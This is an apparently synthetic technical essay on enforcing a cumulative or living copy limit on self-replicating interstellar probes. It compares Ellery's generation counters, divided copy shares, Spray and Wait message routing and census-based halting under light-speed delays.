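# Enforcing a total copy limit on self-replicating probes across a galaxy

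## Self-replicating probes, copy limits and the speed of light

A self-replicating probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that flies to another star, mines the asteroids or moons there and builds copies of itself, which fly on to further stars and do the same. Its makers may want a firm limit on how many probes ever exist. A single factory could easily keep count and stop at the limit, but nobody can keep such a count up to date across a galaxy, because no signal travels faster than light. A message from one side of our Galaxy to the other takes about 100,000 years, far longer than a probe would need to build a copy.

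The makers could give the first probe the full allowance of copies and have each probe split its remaining allowance with its offspring, so that no probe has to consult another. Alternatively, the probes could report to one another, keep a running estimate of their number, and copy only by some form of agreement. Very little published work compares these approaches for probes. Space engineers have written a few papers on limiting replication, and computer scientists have proved many results about what distant machines can agree on, mostly without considering spacecraft.

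The theory of machines that copy themselves goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann in the late 1940s. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, describes von Neumann's simplest example, a pattern on a grid made up of a box of 80 by 400 squares and a tail of 150,000 squares that holds coded instructions. The box first follows the instructions to build a second box without a tail, then copies the tail and attaches the copy to the new box. The second step matters for any limit on copying, because everything written in the tail passes to the offspring unchanged. If the tail held a permission to make, say, a million copies, ordinary replication would give every new machine the same permission.

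The number of probes grows exponentially because every copy can make more copies. After *k* doublings, one probe has become 2^*k*, which is about a thousand after ten doublings and about a billion after thirty. Freitas's design, REPRO, uses the same kind of growth to build its factory. The probe weighs 10.7 million tonnes at launch, nearly all of it fusion fuel, and cruises at 12 per cent of the speed of light. On arrival it sets down 443 tonnes of machinery on a small moon of a giant planet. That machinery alone would need 390,000 years to build a new ship, so for the first 500 years it builds only more machinery. By then it has grown into a factory of some 346,000 tonnes, which can finish a ship in another 500 years. Freitas also calculated that if the machinery grew for 1,500 years before it started building ships, the factory's output would then use up the whole moon in 33 years.

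### How the demand for a limit arose

Concern about runaway probes grew out of a quarrel over extraterrestrials. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any civilisation able to build a self-replicating probe would do so, because it is such a cheap way to explore. As Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) recounts, Tipler pointed out that the makers need pay only for the first few probes. The rest of the Galaxy follows "with no further expense to the original species". Tipler allowed 300 million years for the job, a small part of the Galaxy's age. Since nobody has found such a probe in the Solar System, Tipler concluded that no other technological civilisation exists. (Tipler popularised the probes but did not invent them: the reference work *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits Freitas with the first quantitative engineering analysis, and traces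 the informal idea to several writers of the late 1970s.)

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983. According to Centauri Dreams, they argued that such probes are too much like a virus for anyone to build. Once released, the probes would spread unchecked and endanger their makers along with everyone else. At the replication rate Sagan and Newman assumed, which was much higher than Tipler's, they would consume a huge fraction of the Galaxy's raw materials. A prudent civilisation would therefore not build them. On this view, the absence of probes is evidence that extraterrestrials are prudent, and they may still be numerous.

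Sagan and Newman's reply to Tipler has an obvious gap, because it requires every civilisation to be prudent and Tipler needs only one that is not. Ellery (2022) makes this objection in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, and calculates that 24 generations with two offspring per probe would produce 424 billion probes, in about a million years if they travel at a tenth of the speed of light. What matters for a copy limit is that the makers play no part in what happens after the first launch. Both sides agree on this, although Tipler counted it as a saving and Sagan and Newman saw it as a danger.

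A limit built into the probes would keep the saving and remove the danger. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) takes roughly this position. It argues that the technology is too useful for anyone to give up, and therefore proposes to limit copying with an internal counter modelled on the chromosome ends that shorten each time a cell divides.

Nobody can build a self-replicating probe today. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, finds nothing in physics that forbids one, but lists several unsolved problems: concentrating ore without gravity or water, making furnace linings from raw rock, producing computer chips far from any industry, and keeping a machine working for tens of thousands of years when the longest any has lasted in space is about fifty. Ellery, who is more hopeful, reported in 2022 that 3D printing had produced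 electric motors but not working computing devices.

### Two kinds of cap

The cap, N, is the maximum number of probes that the makers allow. It can be cumulative or living. A cumulative cap limits all the probes ever built, including dead ones. A living cap limits the number that exist at any one time, so a new probe may replace a dead one.

A fleet that respects a cumulative cap of N also respects a living cap of N, but a fleet that respects only the living cap can build far more than N probes over time. Freitas thought that good error correction might extend a factory's working life to perhaps 5,000 years. If every probe lasted that long and was always replaced, a living cap of N would permit about 200 × N probes over a million years (own calculation). Makers who worry about copying errors would then face about 200 times as many chances for one to occur as under a cumulative cap.

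Under the cumulative cap, the fleet can only shrink once the last permitted copy exists, and it eventually dies out. However, this cap doesn't require news of which probes have died, because a death never makes room for another copy. Under the living cap, a dead probe can be safely replaced only after news of its death arrives, and that news takes time to travel.

### A running example

Suppose N is 2^37 (137,438,953,472), or roughly one probe for each star in the Galaxy. Suppose also that the number of probes doubles every 500 years when growth is unconstrained, and that the Galaxy is 100,000 light-years across. A probe that has landed and turned itself into a factory still counts as one probe.

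The 500 years come from Freitas's design, but they simplify it. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, restate the schedule: 500 years to build the factory, then one exact copy every 500 years. The first copy therefore appears only after 1,000 years. Leave out travel and breakdowns, and count time in steps of 500 years. The number of probes P at step *n* is the number at the step before, plus one new copy from every probe that had already landed two steps earlier:

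P(*n*) = P(*n* − 1) + P(*n* − 2)

This is the Fibonacci rule. Its terms grow by a factor of about 1.618 per step, so the design's true doubling time is about 720 years. Starting from one probe, the total passes 2^37 at step 54, after 27,000 years, compared with 18,500 years for a flat doubling time of 500 years (own calculation). The 500-year figure is too short, but not by enough to change any conclusion about limits. Other authors expect much faster copying. Ellery supposes that replication takes a few years at most.

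Travel soon becomes the bottleneck, so neither figure predicts when the Galaxy would fill. Suppose each new probe goes to a fresh star, probes spread at a tenth of light speed, and stars are as dense everywhere as they are near the Sun, about 0.004 per cubic light-year. Doubling every 500 years then outruns the supply of reachable stars after some 12,000 years, at around 17 million probes (own calculation). After that, travel speed limits growth, and crossing the whole Galaxy takes about a million years. Probes can still multiply exponentially inside any small region if they stay and copy themselves there. Freitas estimated that one moon 100 kilometres wide holds enough material for about 40,000 ships.

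At REPRO's launch mass, the full permitted fleet of 2^37 probes would weigh about a fiftieth as much as the Moon, spread too thinly across the Galaxy for anyone to notice. If the probes found enough room and material, twelve more doublings would bring the fleet to the mass of the Earth (own calculation). Most of what Sagan and Newman feared would come from doublings beyond the cap.

### Out of contact

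Two probes, A and B, are 1,000 light-years apart and at rest relative to each other, with synchronized clocks. A starts a copy in the year 5000. The report reaches B in the year 6000 at the earliest, so B cannot take A's copy into account before then. Likewise, when A starts its copy, it cannot have received a report of any copy that B started after the year 4000. During the 2,000 years from 4000 to 6000, the start of any copy by B is therefore spacelike separated from the start of A's copy, meaning that not even light could travel from either event to the other.

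The term applies to events, not to the probes themselves. A and B may exchange messages constantly for a million years, but no signal can travel from either act of copying to the other. According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds can put the two acts in different orders, so there is no fact about which came first. A "first come, first served" rule therefore has no meaning until the makers choose a reference clock, and even then neither probe can tell at the time whether it was first. The living cap has the same problem, because "at one time" also needs an agreed clock. A cumulative cap avoids it by counting every probe ever built, in whatever order.

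In the running example, A needs 2,000 years to send B a question and receive the answer. That is four doubling times, long enough for one probe to become sixteen. The same exchange between opposite edges of the Galaxy takes 200,000 years.

Suppose that N − 1 probes exist, that A and B both have correct records of this, and that each has the material for one more. If both build, the total reaches N + 1 and exceeds the cap. If neither does, the total stays at N − 1, leaving one permitted probe unbuilt. They could negotiate first, but each round would take 2,000 years. Alternatively, the makers could have assigned the last copy to A before launch. That rule works instantly at any distance, but if a collision destroys A, B may not build the missing probe and cannot quickly learn that it is missing.

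The makers want the fleet never to exceed the cap but also not to stop far below it, and these goals conflict even in this small case. Either would be easy to meet alone, by banning copying or by leaving it unrestricted. A probe without current information about the total has to err towards too many copies or too few, and its makers must decide in advance which. Exceeding the cap is the more serious mistake, because an excess probe can itself copy and no recall order can reach it faster than light. A shortfall leaves some stars unvisited, but later probes may be able to visit them.

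### Shares and their faults

The rule that gave the last copy to A extends to all the copies at once. Each probe has a share, which is the maximum number of probes that it and all its future descendants may total. The first probe starts with a share of N. When a probe copies itself, it hands off part of its share to the new probe and deducts that part from its own. A probe with a share of 1 may not copy itself. Since a hand-off only moves permission from one probe to another, the total cannot exceed N as long as every hand-off is exact, however far apart the probes are and whether or not they ever exchange a signal.

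In von Neumann's terms, the share is the one entry on the tail that a parent must divide instead of copying. The rest of the replication process favours exact copying, and the probes that carry the share must work for thousands of years in conditions that no existing machine has survived for even a century. A share can be lost, duplicated or corrupted. It is lost if its holder breaks down or never arrives, so that the permission goes unused and the fleet ends up smaller than it might have been. It is duplicated if two probes both carry it as theirs to use, which lets their descendants together outnumber what the makers allowed. It is corrupted if an error changes its recorded size, upward or downward.

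## Counting generations instead of copies

In Ellery's design for a built-in limit, each probe carries a generation counter rather than a share of the total copy limit. The counter falls by one at each replication, and the probe cannot copy itself when the counter reaches zero. The idea grew out of work on self-replicating factories for the Moon. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve* (2019), Ellery and Eiben wanted to control those factories partly by withholding the sodium and chlorine they would need from Earth, and mentioned a counter only in passing. Ellery later conceded that withholding supplies would not work for an interstellar probe, which draws on no central depot. The limit therefore has to be built into the probe.

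### A tail of blank memory cells

The chromosome ends that Ellery took as a model are called telomeres. A human telomere starts out 10,000 to 15,000 DNA bases long and loses 50 to 200 of them at each cell division. When it is down to 4,000 to 6,000 bases the cell stops dividing, usually after about 50 divisions, a ceiling that biologists call the Hayflick limit. (The biology may be less tidy than this. *Replicative senescence induction in single cells is not predicted by telomere length* (2026), an experiment on human connective-tissue cells, casts doubt on telomere length as the trigger in any individual cell. That weakens the precedent but not the design, because engineers can decide for themselves what an empty counter does.)

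The probe keeps its instructions in magnetic core memory, an array of small magnetic rings that each store one bit. Ellery prefers this memory, used in 1960s computers, to modern chips because radiation seldom corrupts it. A row of blank cells, called the tail, leads into the array, with one blank cell for each replication still allowed.

A dividing cell disappears into its two daughters, and both daughters have shortened telomeres. A probe that builds a copy is still there afterwards with its own tail, so Ellery requires parent and offspring to drop together, from C cells to C − 1. Each round of replication has four stages:

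1. The parent physically removes one blank cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter sets how many offspring the parent will build in this round, normally two.
3. The parent assembles blank memory for the offspring, including a tail as short as its own now is.
4. The parent copies its instructions into the new memory.

Ellery argues that removing a piece of hardware is more robust than lowering a stored number. This is true of the parent's own tail, which a bit error cannot lengthen, but less true of an offspring's tail, which the parent makes from local raw material. A parent with ten cells and two offspring leaves three tails of nine, or 27 cells where there were ten, and nothing physical prevents the parent from making a new tail too long. A stock of parts that the probe cannot manufacture would be a stricter limit. Marinko (2026), in *What the Comments Taught Me*, points out that a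 factory ship carrying such parts must stop when they run out, so the number of copies it can make is the stock divided by the amount each copy needs.

### The second counter

Ellery considers the design reliable as long as each parent builds one offspring per round. A parent that builds two needs an extra loop, such as a toggle switch, to record whether it has built the second one yet. Ellery warns that this loop could fail and cause uncontrolled replication. The paper compares this to cancer, in which cells often reactivate telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, and then divide without limit.

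The parent removes one cell per round, before it builds any offspring. If the toggle sticks, the round never ends, and the parent keeps building offspring without shortening its tail again. A probe with ten cells would remove one and then build offspring with nine cells each for as long as it lasts. Each of these can start a line of 3^9, or 19,683, probes even if its own toggle works perfectly (own calculation).

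As a last resort, Ellery would store a computer virus in the probe's memory that activates when a parent begins a third offspring in the same round. The virus would give every neural network controlling the probe the settings of a quine, a program whose only output is a copy of itself. The networks would then do little else, so the probe could no longer run its factory. Ellery prefers this to setting all the connection strengths to zero because metal whiskers, thin filaments that grow spontaneously on some metals, might bridge the broken connections. The virus's trigger must count offspring separately from the toggle, or a stuck toggle would disable both safeguards.

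Ellery argues for a second offspring on grounds of speed, since a fleet reaches 1.5 million machines in 13 rounds with two offspring per round, against 20 or 21 rounds with one. But two per round is faster only if a factory can build both at the same time. Freitas's factory builds one ship at a time, so 13 rounds of two would take it 26 building periods, and the single-offspring fleet would finish first (own calculation).

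Making two offspring per round instead of one shortens the lines of descent, which matters if errors accumulate from copy to copy. For a fleet of about 280 billion, the longest line is 24 copies with two offspring per round and 38 with one, but the averages are closer, at 16 and 19 (own calculation). In later work, Ellery has kept the generation counter and put more emphasis on error-correcting codes. Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI*, suggests extra layers of coding for critical instructions such as the number of offspring. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, again combines codes with a generation limit.

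### How many probes thirteen generations allow

A limit on generations fixes the total number of probes only if the makers also specify whether parents keep reproducing after their first cycle. In an example from *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, each machine builds two offspring per cycle, and the process runs for two cycles. If parents stop after one cycle, there are seven machines at the end: the original, two daughters and four granddaughters. If the original keeps building, it adds two more daughters in the second cycle, for a total of nine.

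The gap widens quickly. G is the starting value of the counter, and *r* is the number of offspring per round. The last column uses G = 13 and *r* = 2, Ellery's values for the Moon.

| What the parent does | Greatest total | With G = 13, *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Has *r* offspring, then stops for good | (*r*^(G+1) − 1)/(*r* − 1) | 16,383 |
| Goes on copying, and its counter falls along with its offspring's | (1 + *r*)^G | 1,594,323 |
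| Goes on copying, and only its offspring's counters fall | none | no limit |

In the last row the counter still limits each line of descent to 13 copies, but any probe that may copy can have any number of daughters. Suppose each of these probes builds one offspring every 500 years and none ever dies. The fleet then passes 2^37 probes in the 46th round, after 23,000 years, compared with 18,500 years for a fleet with no counter (own calculation).

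Wear would eventually stop such a fleet. If each factory lasts 5,000 years, long enough to make ten copies, the total levels off at about 11 trillion, some 80 times the cap (own calculation). A designer could produce this fleet by mistake, by shortening the offspring's tail but not the parent's.

Ellery clearly intends the middle row, where parent and offspring replicate together in each generation. The paper on curbing replication uses the formula (1 + *r*)^*i* after *i* generations, and its figure of 1.5 million for 13 generations is 3^13, rounded down. In the same paper, the first probe builds 48 offspring over 24 generations, or two per generation.

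The paper gives a total of 424 billion probes for those 24 generations, but the lockstep rule yields 3^24, or 282 billion. The larger number comes from a different formula in Ellery's companion paper on probes and extraterrestrials, which adds 3^1, 3^2 and so on up to 3^24. Under the lockstep rule, each of these terms is already the whole fleet at the end of a round, including older probes, so the sum counts the same probes repeatedly. The sum would be correct, apart from omitting the first probe, if every probe made three copies and then stopped.

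Ellery and Eiben used the same sum in 2019 and got about 2 million machines for 13 generations, a figure that later became 1.5 million. The companion paper also miscounts the first probe's offspring, giving 80 instead of 60 for 20 rounds of three offspring each.

These arithmetic errors don't affect the mechanism, but they would matter to anyone choosing the length of a tail. In the running example, with N = 2^37 and two offspring per round, 24 cells would allow about twice the cap. Ellery's 2024 paper gives 23 generations as enough to spread through the Galaxy, and that many cells would allow 94 billion probes, about two-thirds of the cap. Each cell multiplies the total by three, so no other tail length comes closer to the cap without exceeding it.

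### Fixed generations in earlier models

The first row of the table is the oldest. *Self-replicating systems* (von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980), by two NASA engineers, analysed several ways for a factory to multiply, and their *Sequences Generated by Self-Replicating Systems* (Darbro and von Tiesenhausen, 1983) calculated how many machines each would produce. In Option A, a machine builds all its *n* replicas at once, which the engineers thought impractical because of the amount of material it would have to move. In Option B, it builds them one after another, and the whole population stops at a set time. In Option C, it also builds them one after another, but no machine may have more than *m* ancestors. If each machine builds two replicas, and *m* = 3 in Option C, then Options A, B and C produce 127, 33 and 15 machines respectively in six time steps.

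Darbro and von Tiesenhausen set these limits to protect quality, not for safety. They expected a defective replica to become more likely with each replication, so they restricted the number that one machine builds. Option B still lets the earliest branches run through more generations than the later ones, which they expected to lower quality. Option C avoids this by capping the number of ancestors. Its total is (*n*^(*m*+1) − 1)/(*n* − 1) machines, and the last one is finished after *m* × *n* time steps.

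Option C fits the running example surprisingly well. With two offspring each and 36 generations, the total is 2^37 − 1, one probe short of the cap. But it takes 72 steps, while a lockstep counter with one offspring per round takes 37. It also does badly on what its designers cared about, the number of copies between a probe and the original. Half of its probes belong to the last generation, so the average probe is about 35 copies removed from the original, compared with 18.5 in the lockstep fleet (own calculation).

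The word "generation" means different things in the two schemes. Darbro and von Tiesenhausen count ancestors, while Ellery's tail counts rounds of replication, which a probe can use up without gaining ancestors. For example, the last of the first probe's 48 offspring is only one copy away from the original, but it starts with an empty tail and can never copy itself.

Valdes and Freitas arrived at the same total as Option C while studying how quickly probes could explore a given number of stars. Each of their probes builds *m* offspring and the line ends after G generations, with both numbers fixed in the design. (Their *m* corresponds to Darbro and von Tiesenhausen's *n*.) They recommend choosing *m* and G so that the fleet has no more probes than the mission needs.

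The first probe also divides the region to be explored into *m* parts with equal numbers of stars and assigns one to each daughter, which divides its part among its own daughters in the same way. If the whole fleet is to visit N* stars, each first-generation daughter receives (N* − 1)/*m* of them. Since every probe explores one star, this is also the total number of probes in that daughter's line, including the daughter itself. Valdes and Freitas introduced the division to calculate travel times, but it effectively gives each daughter a share of the total number of probes.

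### The counter as a share

Ellery's counter contains a share as well. Take the version with one offspring per round, and let T(C) be the greatest number of probes that a probe with C cells can lead to, itself included. With no cells left it cannot copy, so T(0) = 1. With C cells it can make one copy, after which there are two probes with C − 1 cells each. So

T(C) = 2 × T(C − 1), and therefore T(C) = 2^C.

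A probe with C cells thus holds a share of 2^C. Removing one cell from each tail leaves the parent and offspring with half of this share each, as in an ordinary hand-off. An empty tail is a share of 1. The cap therefore holds for the same reason as it does with shares. The same arithmetic applies to dividing biological cells, where 50 doublings produce 2^50 cells, or about 10^15, the figure Ellery quotes.

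The other rows of the table translate in the same way. With *r* offspring per round in lockstep, the parent divides its share into 1 + *r* equal parts and keeps one. If parents stop after their first *r* offspring, T(C) = 1 + *r* × T(C − 1), so the parent keeps a share of 1 and divides the rest equally among its offspring. A parent whose counter never falls gives away permission without losing any, so it would need T(C) = T(C) + T(C − 1), which no finite number satisfies because T(C − 1) is at least 1.

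The tail records a probe's share as a logarithm, so 37 cells stand for 137 billion probes, and one cell too many doubles the share. With this notation and one offspring per round, a parent can only halve its share, whether the new probe is bound for a rich cluster or for a single star with nothing beyond it, and the cap itself has to be a power of two. A share of 2^37 written out in full as a binary number takes 38 bits, one more than the tail has cells, and a parent can split it at any point.

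## Splitting one fixed budget among offspring

A probe with a share *n* greater than 1 gives its copy a share *k* and keeps *n* − *k*. The makers only have to choose *k*, which may be any whole number from 1 to *n* − 1. The probe needs no information beyond its own share to make the split, and it transfers the copy's share at the factory before the copy leaves.

### Why the total never exceeds N

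A hand-off replaces a share of *n* with shares of *k* and *n* − *k*, so the shares of the whole fleet always add up to N. Every share is at least 1, so there can never be more than N probes.

The sum comes to N whichever clock is used to define the fleet "at one time", even though distant probes have no common present. A second version of the proof makes no reference to time, delays or the order of events. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats a budget as a set of numbered units, each with exactly one owner. The paper is about AI agents that pass parts of a spending limit to other agents, but the same accounting applies to probes, with the units numbered from 1 to N. Because *k* is never more than *n* − 1, every probe has at least one unit that it never gives away. No other probe can ever own that unit, so each probe has a different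 one, and there are at most N probes.

This version is also practical because a probe can store the first and last numbers of its block of units and split the block in two at each hand-off. If the parent always keeps the lower part, the lowest number in each probe's block is a unique serial number.

The proof counts every probe ever built, working or not, so its cap is cumulative. In Zhu and Wang's accounts, a dead probe's share belongs in the column for forfeited units, which never become available again.

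Shares are also the only way to limit probes that never consult one another. Zhu and Wang prove the basic case, which covers two probes, A and B, with one permitted copy left between them. A has the same information whether or not B is building, so if it may build in one case, it may build in the other. The same is true of B. Unless the last copy is assigned to one of them in advance, both may build it. The argument extends to a whole fleet. Each probe and its descendants form a line, which can reach some maximum size without hearing from any other line. Every line might reach its maximum, so the cap holds only if the maximums add up to N or less. The maximums are then shares, whatever the designer calls them, as with Ellery's counter.

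Computer scientists have used this arithmetic since the 1980s. In Watson's 1987 patent application, *Garbage collection in a computer system*, each pointer to a memory cell has a weight. When a program copies a pointer, the old and new pointers receive weights that add up to the old one. According to *System Description for a Scalable, Fault-Tolerant, Distributed Garbage Collector*, this saves a message, because a machine can copy a pointer without notifying the cell's owner. Once a weight is too small to divide, the system replaces it with a "null weight" that machines may copy any number of times, and it may then never free some memory. A computer can tolerate that, but a probe with a share of 1 has to stop copying itself.

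Databases use a stricter version. The example in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) is a number that starts at 40 and must never fall below 10, so a total of 30 can be subtracted. Each server holds the right to subtract a share of that 30, may transfer some of its share to other servers, and must refuse any subtraction larger than what it has left.

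### A budget of sixteen

Take N = 16, and let every probe hand over half of its share at each step.

| Step | Probes | Share of each | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 16 |

After step 4, no probe may copy itself. The first probe has built four daughters, with shares of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Of the sixteen probes, one is the original, four are direct copies of it, six are copies of those copies, four are three copies removed from the original and one is four copies removed.

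Delays change when the fleet reaches 16 probes, but not its final size. Suppose the eldest daughter, with its share of 8, flies for 3,000 years before it can build anything. Meanwhile, the first probe's half of the budget runs out, and the fleet stays at nine probes until the daughter lands. It and its descendants then build the remaining seven.

If the daughter breaks up on the way, only nine probes are ever built, eight of them working. The daughter used just one of its eight units, so the first probe could reissue the other seven and the cumulative total would still be 16. Reissuing all eight would allow a seventeenth probe, which is permitted only if the cap counts living probes rather than every probe ever built.

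Both options depend on the daughter really being dead. If it is only late, and the first probe has already reissued seven units, the fleet can grow to 23 (own calculation). Zhu and Wang describe the same problem in payments. A sender who gives up waiting cannot tell a failed payment from one whose confirmation is slow, so no waiting time makes a refund safe. They keep the money reserved until someone proves that the payment did not and cannot happen. Under the plain share rule, no probe reissues units, so a late probe cannot break the cap.

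### Three ways to divide

The cap holds for any *k*, so the makers can choose *k* based mainly on speed and on the length of the longest chain of hand-offs, along which copying errors may accumulate. The table assumes that each probe with permission builds one copy per step, and it leaves out travel and breakdowns (own calculation).

| Division rule | *k* | Steps, N = 16 | Steps, N = 2^37 | Longest chain, N = 2^37 |
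|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even halves | *n*/2 | 4 | 37 | 37 |
| One unit at a time | 1 | 15 | 137 billion | 1 |
| All but one | *n* − 1 | 15 | 137 billion | 137 billion |

Every rule takes at least 37 steps, because the fleet can at most double in a step, with each probe building one copy. Halving takes exactly 37 steps, or 18,500 years if each step lasts 500 years. The other two rules take 69 trillion years, about 5,000 times the present age of the universe.

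If the first probe gives each daughter one unit of the budget, every daughter is a direct copy of the original, which is ideal for accuracy. But a daughter with a share of 1 can never copy itself, so the first probe has to do all the building. If its factory wears out after 5,000 years and ten copies, the fleet stops growing at eleven probes.

If each probe passes all but one unit of its budget to a single offspring, each factory has to build only one copy, so wear hardly matters. The danger is that one ship always carries the entire remaining budget. If one ship in a thousand fails, the expansion ends after about a thousand probes on average (own calculation).

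Halving is much less affected by both problems. Even if every factory wears out after ten copies, the fleet reaches almost 99 per cent of the cap, because each factory then has only about a thousandth of its original share left (own calculation). The rules also differ in how far the fleet can exceed the cap when an error duplicates a share.

Makers who worry about long chains can shorten them with little delay. After *s* steps of unrestricted doubling, the number of probes exactly *i* copies removed from the original is the binomial coefficient C(*s*, *i*), the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *s* steps added a link to the chain. After 38 steps, 155 billion probes would be no more than 19 copies removed, which exceeds the cap. One extra step, or 500 years, is therefore enough to cut the longest chain from 37 to 19. Forty steps would cut it to 16 and fifty to 12 (own calculation).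 Each probe would have to store how many copies removed it is and give smaller shares to offspring near the end of a permitted chain. With 38 steps, however, the average falls only from 18.5 copies removed under plain halving to about 16.6.

### Spray and Wait

The closest working precedent comes from wireless networks whose members, called nodes, are usually out of range of one another, such as tracking devices on wild animals or radios in moving cars. A node carries a message until it meets another node, then passes on a copy. The simplest method, epidemic routing, gives a copy to every node that doesn't have one, which clogs the network when traffic is heavy. *Efficient Routing in Intermittently Connected Mobile Networks* (Spyropoulos, Psounis and Raghavendra, 2008) describes a protocol called Spray and Wait, which limits each message to a fixed number of copies, L.

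The binary version applies the share rule to messages, with even halves. The source starts with all L copies. When a node with more than one copy meets a node with none, it hands over half of its copies, rounded down, and keeps the rest. A node with one copy left stops sharing and waits until it meets the message's destination. A node needs to store the message only once, so the "copies" it holds are permissions. *Learning Decentralized Routing Policies via Graph Attention-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which tests the protocol on simulated lunar rovers, calls the number of permissions a copy counter and starts it at the square root of the number of rovers.

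Spyropoulos and colleagues compare halving with source spraying, in which only the source hands out copies, one to each node it meets. They prove that halving minimises the expected time until all L copies have been handed out, provided that every node's movements follow the same statistical pattern and do not depend on any other node's.

Their proof represents any division rule as a tree. The root is the number L. Each number greater than 1 branches into the part that a node hands over and the part that it keeps, until only ones remain. Every such tree has L ones at its tips and L − 1 branchings, whatever the rule. On average, the network works through all branchings at the same level in parallel. Only nodes with more than one copy can hand any over, so the more of these there are at each stage, the sooner the spraying ends. A balanced tree has the most, and halving produces a balanced tree.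 (The two slow rules for probes produce the most lopsided trees possible. One leans towards the parent and the other towards the offspring.)

The argument for halving relies on averages and isn't quite exact. Suppose that nodes without the message are plentiful, and measure time in units of the average wait for one node to meet one of them. Splitting six copies into three and three takes 3.75 waits to finish, while splitting them into four and two takes 3.67. With eight copies, halving is faster, at 4.31 waits against 4.61 for the next best first split (own calculation). The exception is small and has not hurt the protocol's standing. Diana and Lochin (2011) write in *Modelling the Delay Distribution of Binary Spray and Wait Routing Protocol* that most studies of such networks use the binary version as a reference because of its proven optimality.

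Simulations show how much a copy limit can reduce transmissions. In *Efficient Routing for Safety Applications in Vehicular Networks*, Psounis (2009) reports a simulation in which 100 nodes moved around a 500-by-500 grid and sent between 200 and 1,000 messages. Epidemic routing made 56,000 to 144,000 transmissions, at least ten times as many as Spray and Wait with 10 or 16 copies per message. The two were about equally fast in light traffic, but in heavy traffic Spray and Wait delivered messages 1.8 to 3.3 times as fast as the other protocols, and epidemic routing delivered fewer than half of its messages. *Performance Evaluation of Delay Tolerant Network Protocols to Improve Nepal Earthquake Rescue* (2026) reports that Spray and Wait delivered 458 of 484 messages in a simulated earthquake rescue network, while unlimited copying congested the network.

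The protocol did worse when nodes moved by random walk, taking small steps in random directions. Spyropoulos and colleagues found that the copies then stayed near the source and each carrier took a long time to cross the network. More copies would not have helped much, because carriers rarely met new nodes. For such networks, the researchers propose a variant, Spray and Focus, in which a node with a single copy may pass it to a node that has met the destination more recently.

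### Where probes differ from messages

The rule applies to probes, and so does the proof of the cap, which doesn't depend on how anything moves. The results about speed and efficiency apply only in part.

In a wireless network, copying takes almost no time, but meeting a new node takes a long time. In Psounis's example, a radio sends a small message in eight milliseconds, during which a fast car moves less than a metre. A probe builds the recipient itself, so it never waits for a chance meeting. Building takes 500 years in the running example, while a flight to a neighbouring star six light-years away takes about 60 years at a tenth of light speed. The theorem about random meetings is therefore of little use for probes early in the expansion, but the simple doubling argument already proves that no rule is faster than halving.

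A message also has one destination, so most of its copies are spares. With 100 nodes, Spyropoulos and colleagues calculate that 13 copies are enough to bring the expected delay within twice the best possible, and two are enough to bring it within ten times. Probes meant to visit every star have no spares, so a fleet with 13 per cent of its permitted probes leaves 87 per cent of the stars unvisited.

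Exceeding the copy limit L also does less harm in these networks than it would among probes. A message can never have more copies than there are nodes, and messages in these simulations expired after a set time, so the excess only wastes some capacity temporarily. Spray and Wait's good record is evidence that a divided allowance is simple and efficient, but nobody has had to rely on one as a hard safety limit.

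The theorem's most serious failure is its assumption that probes move through a well-mixed network. Probes spread outward from one place, and a new probe's prospects depend on where it goes, so their movement is closer to the random walk. At the density of stars near the Sun, the average spacing is about 6.3 light-years. If the budget were 137 billion probes, and every probe sent its offspring only to the next star and halved its share each time, no line could get more than about 230 light-years from home before its shares fell to 1. That region contains only about 210,000 stars (own calculation).

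Psounis studied a milder form of this problem, in which some nodes are closer to the destination than others. The best rule depended on how many copies a node had left. With 20, it should usually hand over about half. With four, it should hand over all but one if the other node was closer to the destination, and otherwise keep them all. Psounis had to simplify the equations to solve them, so this rule is approximate. Under Spray and Focus, halving was close to the best for any number of copies, because a node that received a copy by mistake could still pass it on. A probe that has landed and become a factory cannot correct a bad choice of star in that way.

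For probes, having more unvisited stars ahead is equivalent to being closer to the destination. A probe at the edge of the expansion would need nearly all of its parent's share, and one that stays behind would need very little. The makers could also send the early daughters on long flights to regions of their own, as Valdes and Freitas proposed, and match each share to the number of stars in the region. The parent has to estimate that number before the daughter leaves. If the estimate is too high, part of the share will go unused unless the fleet also has a permit controller, a scheme for moving unused permission to where probes need it.

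## Counting probes from a distance

Under the share rule, no probe receives information about the progress of the rest of the expansion, so permission to copy can end up with probes that don't need it. The makers could instead let the probes copy freely, collect a report of every new probe, and order a halt when the total reaches the cap. A total assembled from these reports is called a census here. Collecting it would add little to the probes' work, since in Freitas's design each factory's computers already send status reports home. But the total is out of date by the time anyone can add it up, and the order to halt then takes more time to reach the probes.

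### Stopping a fleet that multiplies freely

Suppose that a single counting station receives the reports and that all the probes are equally far from it. D is the time that a report takes to reach the station plus the time that the order takes to travel back. T is the fleet's doubling time. The probes keep copying throughout the delay, so when the order arrives, the fleet exceeds the cap by a factor of

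2^(D/T).

In the running example, T is 500 years. If the probes are 500 light-years away, D is 1,000 years and the fleet reaches four times the cap. At 5,000 light-years, D is 10,000 years and the fleet reaches about a million times the cap (own calculation). With a cap of 2^37, that fleet would weigh about 260 times as much as the Earth, so a shortage of raw material might well stop its growth before the order did.

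Slower copying reduces the excess, but keeping it below 10 per cent requires extremely slow copying. 2^(D/T) must stay below 1.1, so T must be at least 7.27 times D. For probes 25,000 light-years from the station, D is 50,000 years, so the fleet may double no faster than once every 364,000 years (own calculation). At that rate, one probe would need 13.5 million years to become 2^37 probes.

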